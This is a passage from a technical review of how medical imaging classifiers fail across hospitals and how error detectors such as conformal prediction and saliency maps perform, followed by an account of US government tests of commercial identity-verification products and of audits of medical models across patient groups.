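If one network outlines 1,000 units of tissue, another outlines 800, and their outlines overlap on 720, the Dice score is 2 × 720 / 1,800 = 0.8. A low average score over all pairs of networks is a reason to check the scan.

Networks in an ensemble probably have more chances to disagree, and so to reveal an error, when they outline a structure than when they make a diagnosis, because an outline requires separate decisions about thousands of points. But if every network outlined the same wrong structure, their agreement score would still be 1, the maximum.

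Zenk and colleagues also argue against judging such methods by how well they detect unfamiliar images. When a hospital starts using a model from elsewhere, all its scans are technically unfamiliar, but the model may fail on only a few. The model can also fail on scans that closely resemble its training data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of every diagnosis that the system can't rule out. A list with one entry works like an ordinary answer, and a longer one tells the clinic to involve a person. The most common version has four steps:

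1. The clinic collects n images with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. For each image, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of wrong lists it will tolerate. This value is q.
4. For each new image, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

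With 999 images and α = 0.1, the clinic takes the 900th value. If that value is 0.7, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of 0.3 or more. A scan with probabilities of 0.55 for cancer and 0.45 for healthy gets both diagnoses, while one with 0.03 and 0.97 gets only "healthy".

The method guarantees that the list includes the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, although a poor model produces longer lists. The proof does assume that the new image is exchangeable with the 999 old ones, meaning that the order in which the images arrived does not affect their probabilities. The new image's value is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 900.

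This guarantee is an average over patients, like calibration. Suppose 50 of 1,000 women have cancer. A system that lists "healthy" for the other 950 but leaves cancer off the lists of all 50 who have it achieves 95% coverage, above a 90% target. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for any particular subgroup, and that measured coverage can fall below the target in practice.

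The average also depends on how common each diagnosis is. If the lists are right for 98% of healthy patients and 60% of ill ones, coverage is 94% in a clinic where a tenth of patients are ill and 79% in one where half are. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this by resampling a test set to change the mix of diagnoses. The guarantee no longer held, even though the images came from the same source. A clinic that knows its usual mix from past records can reweight the calibration images to match.

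Coverage can fall much further when patients come from a different hospital. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) studied kidney disease prediction, which is not an imaging task, but the same mathematics applies. With a target of 90%, coverage was 97% on data from the original source and between 22% and 25% on patients from another hospital. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of those patients, which would have looked confident to a doctor, but about three-quarters of these answers were wrong.

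The paper suggests that an operator could treat a drop in coverage as an alarm. But the operator can calculate coverage only by comparing the lists with the true diagnoses, so this method, like any other count of errors, can't be used until those diagnoses are known.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found a similar problem in business records from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage ranged from 84% to almost 100% in validation, but from 12% to 100% afterward. An adaptive version of the method restored average coverage, but its lists became much less informative.

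### Thresholds that fail at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test on chest X-rays. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on X-rays from new NIH patients, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a given finding, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false, depending on the network and the site.

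The networks ranked patients nearly as well at the new hospitals as at the NIH, and sometimes better. For DenseNet-121, the average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with Hanoi. But the thresholds, which the researchers had tuned on NIH data, often failed. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, or about one case out of 121. ViT-B/16 found none. For an enlarged heart, DenseNet-121's sensitivity fell from 0.409 to 0.136.

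A network can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly all ill patients, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose ill patients score about 0.6 and healthy ones about 0.2 at the first hospital, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. At a second hospital, a different X-ray machine lowers the scores to 0.4 and 0.1. The order is still perfect, but the ill patients now score below the threshold, so the software misses all of them.

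The errors went in different directions. ViT-B/16's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 0.495 to 0.700 at Stanford. A hospital therefore can't correct for the move by lowering every threshold by the same amount. Chapagai and colleagues recommend retuning thresholds on a local sample before use, which requires local X-rays with reliable diagnoses.

Adjusting a network's decision threshold for a new source of images helps only if the network still ranks images with the disease above those without it. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* describes a network that recognized every image of diabetic eye disease in its own test set but none of 457 from another source. It assigned those 457 images to other categories and never gave the disease a probability above 0.17. The training images mostly showed advanced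 disease, and the two sources also differed in colour. Correcting the colours restored some of the network's ability to recognize the disease.

A hospital might detect such a change before it has any diagnoses by comparing batches of images. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated changes in patient population and image quality in sets of retinal photographs. The most effective test trained a second classifier to tell the original images from the new ones. If the classifier can do this with images it has not seen before, the two groups must differ. Finding a difference could prompt an operator to recheck the thresholds, but it does not identify the patients whose results are wrong, and the change may be harmless.

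### Confidence and saliency maps

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether anything available at the time of the decision could identify the false flags. They tried the margin, which is the distance in logits between a finding's score and its threshold, and saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing which parts of the image most influenced the score. Vendors and researchers often offer these maps as a safeguard because they expect a doctor to notice when the software has relied on the wrong part of the image.

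The researchers gave each map a concentration score, which is the share of the heat inside the chest divided by the share of the picture that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the picture and contains 96% of the heat, the score is 1.6. A score of 1 means the heat is spread evenly. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays tested | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
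| Share of flags that were false | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Failure AUROC of the margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Failure AUROC of the map's concentration | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding the map to a confidence-based detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The margin's failure AUROC for flagged findings was between about 0.61 and 0.69 across both networks, which is useful but modest. Keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins reduced the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, the share fell from 57% to 42%. The published counts imply that this would have discarded about 412 of 656 false flags, but also about 168 of 504 correct ones. Because hiding low-margin flags would also hide a third of the correct ones, it makes more sense to use the margin to decide which flags a radiologist reads first.

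The saliency maps added almost nothing. When the researchers set up the detector at the NIH and then moved it, the statistical analysis ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 in failure AUROC for either network at any site. Maps for false flags were typically as concentrated on the chest as maps for correct ones. In Hanoi, adding the map made the DenseNet-121 detector worse. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be false after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as less reliable, but the relationship was reversed in Hanoi.

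Part of the explanation is mathematical. DenseNet-121 divides the X-ray into a 10 × 10 grid, and the full map for a finding satisfies

sum of the map over all 100 squares = 100 × (score − constant)

The map therefore shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed over the image. If the score exceeds the constant by 5, the squares add up to 500, whether the evidence comes from a tumour or a harmless shadow on the same lung. A confident false flag comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, usually in the chest, where real disease would be.

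This study doesn't rule out that the maps are useful to doctors, because the researchers did not test how radiologists use them. The concentration score treats heat on the wrong lung as plausible, but a radiologist might notice that mistake. Across 520 findings at Stanford, 57.5% of the hottest points on the DenseNet-121 maps fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 88.8% of the points that other radiologists had marked. The maps helped somewhat with missed findings when the researchers refitted the detector on local diagnoses, with gains of 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and outside site. But a hospital with enough local diagnoses to do this could also use them to retune its thresholds.

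### Methods that report gains

Some newer methods do report improvements over softmax confidence. The best tested is CANARY, the error detector that Shin and Kim built to use the information that softmax discards. It removes the 512 directions in which the network's internal features vary most, since these mainly separate the classes and softmax already uses them. In what remains, it measures how far the image is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combines them:

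S = w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r)

Shin and Kim chose the weight w using ordinary validation images. It was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks, so softmax confidence still contributes most of the result.

CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted image set, and the three losses were negligible. Several rival methods were much worse than softmax on some networks. But CANARY's average failure AUROC was only slightly higher than softmax's, at 0.8545 versus 0.8537 for ViT-B/16 and 0.8406 versus 0.8318 for EfficientNet-B4, where softmax was weakest. The EfficientNet-B4 gain means CANARY correctly orders about 88 more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All the tests used everyday photographs, and Shin and Kim list medical imaging as future work.

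Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, looked for X-rays whose internal features changed a lot when they rotated the image by 15 or 30 degrees. They divided about 43,000 test X-rays into four groups by the size of this change. The least stable group had the highest average confidence, but its sensitivity was 0.25 to 0.30 lower than that of the more stable groups.

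The results don't establish that the method finds confident errors. The high average confidence in the unstable group came from healthy patients, for whom a confident "normal" is usually correct. For patients with disease, confidence was about the same as in the other groups. The AUROC was also higher in the unstable group, which suggests that the networks ranked these patients well and that the fixed threshold of 0.5 was too high for them. A separate threshold for the group, an option Shu and colleagues mention, might recover many of the missed cases. They did not compare their score with softmax confidence as a detector of individual errors. Chapagai and colleagues tested a simpler signal of this kind, the difference between a network's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. It did about as well as the margin for DenseNet-121 at Stanford and worse everywhere else.

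*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped X-rays by their mix of coarse and fine detail, which can vary with the machine and its image processing. The AUROC differed more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, sometimes by nearly twice as much. The grouping could help a developer find weaknesses. It is less useful as a warning for a particular patient, because the most unusual X-rays had a lower AUROC in some datasets and a higher one in others. Without diagnoses, a hospital would not know which applied to its own X-rays.

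The largest reported gain comes from a mammography study that Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues presented at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes their system, which marks each result as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or too uncertain, in which case radiologists should use their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% according to the article's summary), 73.3% with standard software and 61.7% without software. Specificity did not differ significantly.

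These figures probably won't carry over to ordinary screening. When radiologists worked without software, about a third of the mammograms they read as negative were of women with cancer. In the Norwegian screening data, interval cancers followed about 0.2% of exams. The test set must therefore have contained a very high proportion of cancers, and radiologists who see cancer that often may read differently. A small study can also fail to detect a real loss of specificity, and in screening even a small loss would lead to many more healthy women being recalled. Bahl says larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations are needed.

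### What public test sets leave out

Many of these studies use the same images. Bungert, Chapagai, Halimi and their colleagues all used X-rays from the NIH and Stanford collections, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each studied different patients. Some test sets also differ greatly from clinical practice. Three of the six in Bernhardt and colleagues' study contained images only 28 pixels wide, and Halimi and colleagues used equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients.

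The labels contain errors too. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports, and Chapagai and colleagues think that some of the "false" flags at the NIH were real findings that the labels had missed. Even a few wrong labels can make a good confidence score look poor. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, and its score ranks all 100 errors at the bottom. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the benchmark will count 45 of the correct answers as errors and 5 of the errors as correct. It will report 140 errors, about a third of them with high confidence, although the score is perfect.

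Researchers also choose which shifts to test. They can blur images or hold back one hospital's data, but a clinic may encounter a change they didn't include. Benchmarks can have too few examples of rare findings to measure their error rates precisely. The Stanford set, for example, had only 10 X-rays with lung lesions and 16 with a pneumothorax (air around the lung).

None of these benchmarks used identity documents or faces. Identity verification uses similar networks, so it is reasonable to expect some of the same weaknesses, but the problem could be much larger or smaller. An equivalent test would take the documents that a system had accepted, including known forgeries, and check whether the forgeries had lower confidence scores than the genuine documents. Its results might go out of date faster than those of a medical benchmark, because forgers can keep altering their documents until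 one passes, whereas tumours do not change in response to a hospital's software. New forgeries would then no longer be exchangeable with the old ones, so a conformal guarantee based on the old ones would not cover them.

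## Tests of commercial identity checks with real and fake documents

The US government has tested commercial identity checks on people and documents whose true status the testers already knew. Some products made almost no errors, while others rejected most honest people or accepted a large share of fakes. The published results count only final decisions and omit confidence scores, so they don't show whether a better score could have caught the errors.

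### Where the correct answers come from

Testers establish the correct answer before the software processes an image. In a liveness test described in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), a staff member recorded each volunteer's identity before the volunteer took a selfie. If a product then classified the selfie as an attack, the researchers knew the product was wrong.

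*Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally uses smartphone photographs of genuine and counterfeit cards. According to Microblink (2026), a vendor that took part, the testers used government equipment that examines documents at several wavelengths of light to confirm whether each card was genuine. The testers therefore had better evidence than the products, which analyzed only the phone photographs.

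Howard and colleagues distinguish three types of test. A technology test runs algorithms on a fixed collection of stored images, which is cheap and easy to repeat. In a scenario test, volunteers use real phones to simulate the actual task. An operational test measures a system in actual use. If the stored images are public, developers can train their algorithms on them, and the algorithms then score better than they would on new applicants.

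NIST's face recognition evaluation is the best-known technology test. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on border, visa and police photographs and keeps updating the results. NIST reports false match and false non-match rates, broken down by age, sex and country of origin. The evaluation does not test the app that takes the picture, the document check or the liveness check.

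A good face algorithm does not guarantee a good product. Fatima and colleagues tested five complete products, three of which used algorithms that NIST had evaluated. All five refused more than 10% of honest users.

### The first round, 2023 to 2024

Before the Rally, the department ran a Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration with a separate track for each of the three checks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives the main numbers.

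In the document track, 12 products checked 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. The department withheld the detailed error rates to avoid helping fraudsters, but Arun Vemury, who directs its biometrics centre, called them "quite large", according to Biometric Update. Accuracy depended on the state that issued the card and the phone that took the picture. The department recommended choosing products with error rates below 10%, a limit that NIST then adopted in its guidelines.

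The products did better at comparing faces. Nine of 16 rejected fewer than 1% of genuine pairs, although the worst failed to match anyone to their own card. Extracting the portrait from the photographed card caused 55% of the errors, and a test on ready-made portraits would skip that step.

The liveness track had 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 staged attacks. It covered 6 active products, which require the user to act, such as by blinking or turning their head, and 15 passive ones, which only analyse a picture or video. The median active product accepted 85% of live users. Active products made errors on 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults. The median passive product made no errors on live users. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack, but one product accepted 88% of the attacks that used screens and printouts.

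Combining the checks added up their errors. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) covers 3,024 combinations of document, face and liveness products. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use.

SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory ran the tests, uses these figures to promote its testing services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that vendors' own claims are unreliable. Because the department tested the checks separately, many of the combinations are probably not on sale. The 46% is better evidence of the risk of assembling a system from parts than of the acceptance rate of services in use.

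### Document validation

The Rally followed between July 2025 and January 2026, with seven products in its document track. For this track, the department set 10% as the highest acceptable rate for each type of error. Five products accepted too many fakes and four refused too many genuine cards, according to Biometric Update. Only Microblink's product stayed within both limits.

The department anonymized the products, but Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies two of them. The table shows the four products for which press accounts give error rates.

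| Product | Genuine documents refused | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No. 6 (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| No. 5 (Incode) | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| No. 3 | Over 10% | Just under 5.7% |
| No. 4 | Over 97% | Over 10% |

The refusal rate for no. 3 is an inference from Microblink's statement that no other product met both thresholds.

Product no. 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine cards but more than 10% of fakes, so a card that passed was more likely to be fake than one picked at random from all those submitted. If 1% of submitted cards were fake, more than 3% of accepted cards would be fake. An operator who looked only at how many people the product rejected might well have thought it was strict.

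If software accepted submissions at random, its two error rates, the share of genuine cards refused and the share of fakes accepted, would add up to 100%. For example, if it accepted 30% of submissions, it would refuse 70% of genuine cards and accept 30% of fakes. The two rates add up to about 4% for Microblink, 14% for Incode and over 107% for no. 4. Microblink (2026) says that nearly half the products did no better than chance, but Microblink competes with them, and the rates in the table confirm this only for no. 4.

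The choice between the two best products depends on how much harm each type of error does. At their error rates, if 1% of 100,000 applicants were fraudulent, Microblink would wrongly refuse about 3,119 honest applicants and accept 9 fraudulent ones, while Incode would wrongly refuse about 594 and accept 138. Switching from Incode to Microblink would therefore refuse about 20 more honest people for each additional fraud stopped. A bank might accept that if a person could quickly review the refusals, but an agency paying out emergency benefits might not.

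Results at a single setting don't show whether a product is weak or badly tuned. Incode's software might meet both thresholds if the company made it stricter, since it has room to refuse more genuine cards. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on detecting fake IDs, describes a fairer comparison using BPCER₁₀₀, the share of genuine submissions that a system refuses when it is set to let through 1% of attacks. Comparing every product at that point would keep the vendor's choice of setting from affecting the result.

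Fake ID cards also remained hard to detect in a 2025 research competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics, according to Biometric Update. Incode won the track on generalized protection against fakes. But a ranking is a poor substitute for an error rate because the best entrant in a competition can still let many fakes through, as Incode's result in the Rally shows.

Accounts of the Rally's document collection differ. According to Microblink's press release, it held more than 2,000 genuine cards from 23 states and Washington DC, along with thousands of fakes. Microblink's webinar page says 24 states, which matches if Washington DC is counted as a state. Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. It may have confused the document collection with the selfie track, for which Fayyaz (2026), in *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025*, also gives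 two issuing states. The difference matters to a buyer because good results on two states' cards would be weak evidence of performance on cards from the rest of the country.

### Selfie matching

In the selfie track, 1,632 volunteers took selfies with three phone models, and 16 products compared the selfies with the portraits on the volunteers' cards. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* lists the limits the department set.

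| Measure | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to extract a face from the selfie | 5% | 1% |
| Failure to extract a face from the card | 5% | 1% |
| False non-match rate | 5% | 1% |
| False match rate | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Ten products met all the thresholds and five met all the goals. Three had false non-match rates above 50%, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Yevgeniy Sirotin of SAIC suggested that some products had the wrong settings or trouble processing the images. As in the first round, several products had difficulty cropping and extracting the portrait from the card. For a couple of vendors, these failures varied between demographic groups.

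Most products did well against random impostors, meaning volunteers whose selfies the testers compared with other people's cards. Because fraudsters can choose whose card to use, the testers repeated the analysis with pairs of people similar in age, sex and race. The median product's false match rate was about 11 times as high for these pairs, and only seven of the 16 products kept it to an acceptable level. In the first round, the increase was about tenfold.

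Even a good product like Shufti's had a much higher false match rate on demographically similar pairs than on random ones. It made 146 false matches in about 7.9 million random comparisons (0.0018%) and 50 in about 250,000 comparisons of similar pairs (0.02%). Three products stayed below 0.01% on the similar pairs, and of those, only Paravision's also met every other goal.

These pairs are still easier to tell apart than the worst cases, such as an impostor using a sibling's card, because two strangers who share an age group, sex and race may look nothing alike. All the cards in this track were also genuine, so it did not test how well the products handle an altered portrait.

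The department says face comparison has done better than the other checks because the government has tested face recognition for decades and given developers feedback, while document and liveness products have had much less of this, according to *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says* on the homeland security news site HSToday. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. The volunteers in the selfie track weren't trying to resemble anyone else, whereas the fake cards and liveness attacks were designed to deceive.

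### Liveness detection

The Rally's third track tested 6 active and 12 passive products. The table counts the products that met or exceeded the threshold, using figures from Biometric Update.

| | Active (6) | Passive (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected few enough live people | 2 | 8 |
| Accepted few enough attacks | 3 | 1 |

Most of the passive products were convenient but insecure. Eight rarely rejected live people, but seven of those eight accepted too many attacks. These seven would probably draw few complaints in daily use.

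Only two of the 18 products met both thresholds. Paravision's passive product rejected fewer than 0.5% of live people and accepted 1.7% of attacks. An active product from IDEMIA Public Security rejected 4.8% and accepted 3.3%. Identy.io's active product accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of live people, one percentage point over the threshold.

Results can also change with the lighting. In September 2024, Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive products, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of live people, on 634 volunteers. Seven products kept rejections below 3% on all three phone models tested under office lighting with a staff member guiding the volunteer. Four did when an app took the picture automatically, and one did in near darkness. One product rejected nobody in office light, but in the dark it rejected 66% of selfies taken on an iPhone 14 and 4% of those taken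 on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

To estimate the effect on a typical product, the researchers used a model that works with odds:

log odds of rejection = baseline + product effect + phone effect + condition effect

For a typical product in office light, the rejection rate was 1.4%. Low light multiplied the odds of rejection by about 4.1 (a log-odds effect of 1.40), raising the rate to about 5.4%. Automatic capture roughly doubled the odds, for a rate of 2.8%. The choice of phone affected rejections almost as much as the choice of vendor.

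The automatic captures also differed from the staff-guided ones in the colour and direction of the light, so automation may not explain the whole increase. The study included no attacks, but Howard and colleagues point out that rejecting honest users is likely to weaken security. Nearly all users are honest, so an operator that gets complaints about rejections may loosen the threshold for everyone, and the product will then catch fewer attacks even in good light.

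### Complete products on people's own phones

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, instead tested complete products outside the laboratory. Between August 2023 and April 2024, volunteers across the US used their own phones to photograph their ID and their face. Each of the 3,991 people included in the results tried five commercial products in random order, without learning whether they had passed. Fatima and colleagues gave the products code names and counted every refusal of a genuine user, whichever part of the product caused it.

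| Product | Genuine users refused | Error bounds | Groups outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (refused less) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black participants and those with darker skin (refused more) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

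The error bounds are there to separate real differences between groups from chance. The study compared 13 groups, defined by race, gender, age and skin tone. If the researchers had tested each group separately with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the groups had been independent, the risk of at least one false alarm would have been 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. They used a method called the bootstrap to set a single margin for all the groups:

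1. They calculated each group's refusal rate.
2. They drew a new sample of the same size at random from the participants, putting each person back after the draw, so that some people appeared several times and others not at all.
3. They recalculated every group's rate and recorded the largest change in any group.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the 97.5th percentile of the recorded changes as the margin.

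For Dingo, the margin was 5.5 percentage points. Black participants and those with darker skin had refusal rates above 15.8% + 5.5% = 21.3%, so the researchers called the product inequitable. (For Hedgehog, the paper prints an upper bound of 63.1%, but 53.1% plus its margin of 8.2% is 61.3%.)

A group inside the bounds may still be at a disadvantage. Badger could refuse 22% of one group and 14% of people overall and still count as equitable. Only 576 participants were in the darkest skin tone category, and the margins are wider for small groups. Fatima and colleagues note that Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog came close to the upper bound for that category. Counting Dingo, four of the five products had high refusal rates for darker-skinned people. The same people tried every product, so part of the pattern could come from their phones or lighting, but the pattern is still stronger evidence of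 a problem than the "none" entries suggest. The study had no separate category for people with facial differences.

The refusal rates could be too low, because the results leave out people who gave up partway, and those people may have had more trouble with the technology. The rates could instead be too high, because the researchers had not yet separated refusals by cause, and some may have been for reasons such as an expired licence. The results also don't show how well the products stop fraud, because the researchers excluded the known fakes that GSA had submitted to make sure vendors hadn't set their products to accept everyone.

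A final report was supposed to explain the causes. A GSA spokesperson said to expect it in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024), and GSA promised on its website to publish it in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. GSA does not appear to have published the report.

### How much a clean result proves

A product that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out only those rates that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still possible satisfies

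(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials, and below 0.01% about 30,000.

Paravision's worst result for extracting a face from a card was 1 failure in 298 attempts, for Maryland licences photographed with a Google Pixel 7. This observed rate of 0.34% is well within the 1% goal, but by the same kind of calculation, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. The uncertainty is greater for individual states in the document track. If 2,000 cards were split equally among 24 places, each would have about 83, and even with a perfect score on one state's cards, the true error rate for that state could be as high as 3.6%.

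The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers make 10 masks and present each one 30 times. If each mask either always fools the software or never does, the 300 trials contain only as much information as 10. Even if the software rejected all 10 masks, up to 26% of such masks could still fool it.

The selfie track has a similar problem on a larger scale, because its comparisons reuse the same 1,632 volunteers. Comparing each volunteer with the other 1,631 people's cards on three phones gives 7,985,376 comparisons, which fits the "nearly 8 million" that Paravision reports. One poor portrait could produce many false matches, so Paravision's total of 26 false matches, against 60 to 146 for the other products that met the goals, may be less decisive than it looks.

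Even a test with 3,000 fakes puts an upper limit on the error rate only for similar fakes, not for fakes made by new methods.

### Vendors' claims and objections

Vendors can choose whether to reveal which anonymous product was theirs. Those that have done so mostly performed well, but some of their announcements are more favourable than the results. Incode says that its product identified fraudulent documents "at the rates required by the program goals", but it accepted 13.79% of fakes, which exceeds even the looser threshold. Fayyaz describes Shufti's 50 false matches among similar-looking people as within both the threshold and the goal, but the rate of 0.02% is twice the goal of 0.01%. According to Mobile ID World, the vendor Aware announced that no attacks in classes A and B had succeeded against its active liveness product, but the track also included a third class of attack.

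IDEMIA Public Security (2026) accurately announced that it had met all the liveness thresholds. A product can meet them all and still accept one attack in 30, which a customer could easily miss.

Vendors with poor results have said little in public, but they could reasonably object that a laboratory test covers only part of their service. A live service may also check government records or send doubtful cases to a person. Fatima and colleagues say that checking motor vehicle department records could improve results. But a forged card with a real person's details can pass a records check, and staff will review an accepted fake only if something marks it as doubtful.

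The fakes may also have been unusually difficult to detect. That would be a good reason not to treat 13.79% as the share of real-world forgeries that get past Incode, since that share depends on which forgeries criminals use. It would be a weaker excuse for Incode doing badly compared with others. Microblink accepted fewer than 1% of the same fakes while refusing about 3% of genuine cards, so the task was feasible.

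The strictness of the scoring is a fairer complaint. In the selfie track, the department tested each product on three phones with documents from two states, and judged it by the worst of the six combinations. Suppose each combination has 298 test cases and a product's true error rate is 0.3% in all of them. If the results are independent, chance alone will push at least one combination above the 1% goal about a third of the time. A narrow miss is therefore weak evidence against a product. But chance can't explain false non-match rates above 50%, and Howard and colleagues' results suggest that tests in good light with staff present make products look better than they are.

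Vendors could also argue that refusing 10% of honest users is acceptable given the alternatives. Fatima and colleagues argue similarly that visiting an office is less convenient, and that checking only a name, birth date and Social Security number is more open to fraud. This argument is good if the service offers the refused 10% another way to prove who they are, but much weaker if the selfie is the only option.

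The tests also need to be updated as forgery methods change. In September 2026, the department extended its programme to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). Combining these results with older ones may be difficult because researchers measure physical fakes and digitally inserted images in different ways. As of July 2026, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* found no single framework that covered both.

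## Audits of medical image models across hospitals and patient groups

In an audit, researchers run a finished medical model on images with trusted diagnoses and break down its errors by hospital, by patient group or by a change they made to the image. They are looking for errors that don't show up in an overall accuracy figure. In the early audits, researchers mostly trained the networks themselves using standard methods, so the results are evidence about those methods and not about any product on sale.

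### History: the audits of 2018 to 2021

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

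The likely reason is that the hospital an X-ray came from predicted whether it showed pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays did, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network could also identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates affected accuracy, Zech and colleagues drew training samples that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network was about as accurate in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one, accuracy improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

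DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections also predicted the diagnosis. The networks were nearly perfect on new X-rays from the same collections, but their AUROC fell below 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals. Their output depended partly on text markers at the edge of the picture and the position of the patient's shoulders.

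Testing at a second hospital won't reveal every shortcut. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, examined a network that detects pneumothorax. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain (a tube that treats the condition) and 0.77 for patients without one. Most of the pneumothorax patients in the test set already had a drain, so the overall figure mainly reflected patients doctors had already diagnosed. The network did worse on untreated patients, who have the most to lose from a missed diagnosis.

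In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three US collections totalling more than 700,000 chest X-rays and measured how often the networks labelled ill patients "no finding" in each patient group. This error, called underdiagnosis, could mean a patient goes home untreated. It was more common for women, Black patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were higher still for some people who belonged to two under-served groups, such as Hispanic women.

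### A group hidden in an average

Suppose a model detects 90% of the cancers in a test set of 1,000 women with cancer, but only half of those in the 50 women from one patient group.

| | Women with cancer | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 875 | 75 | 92.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

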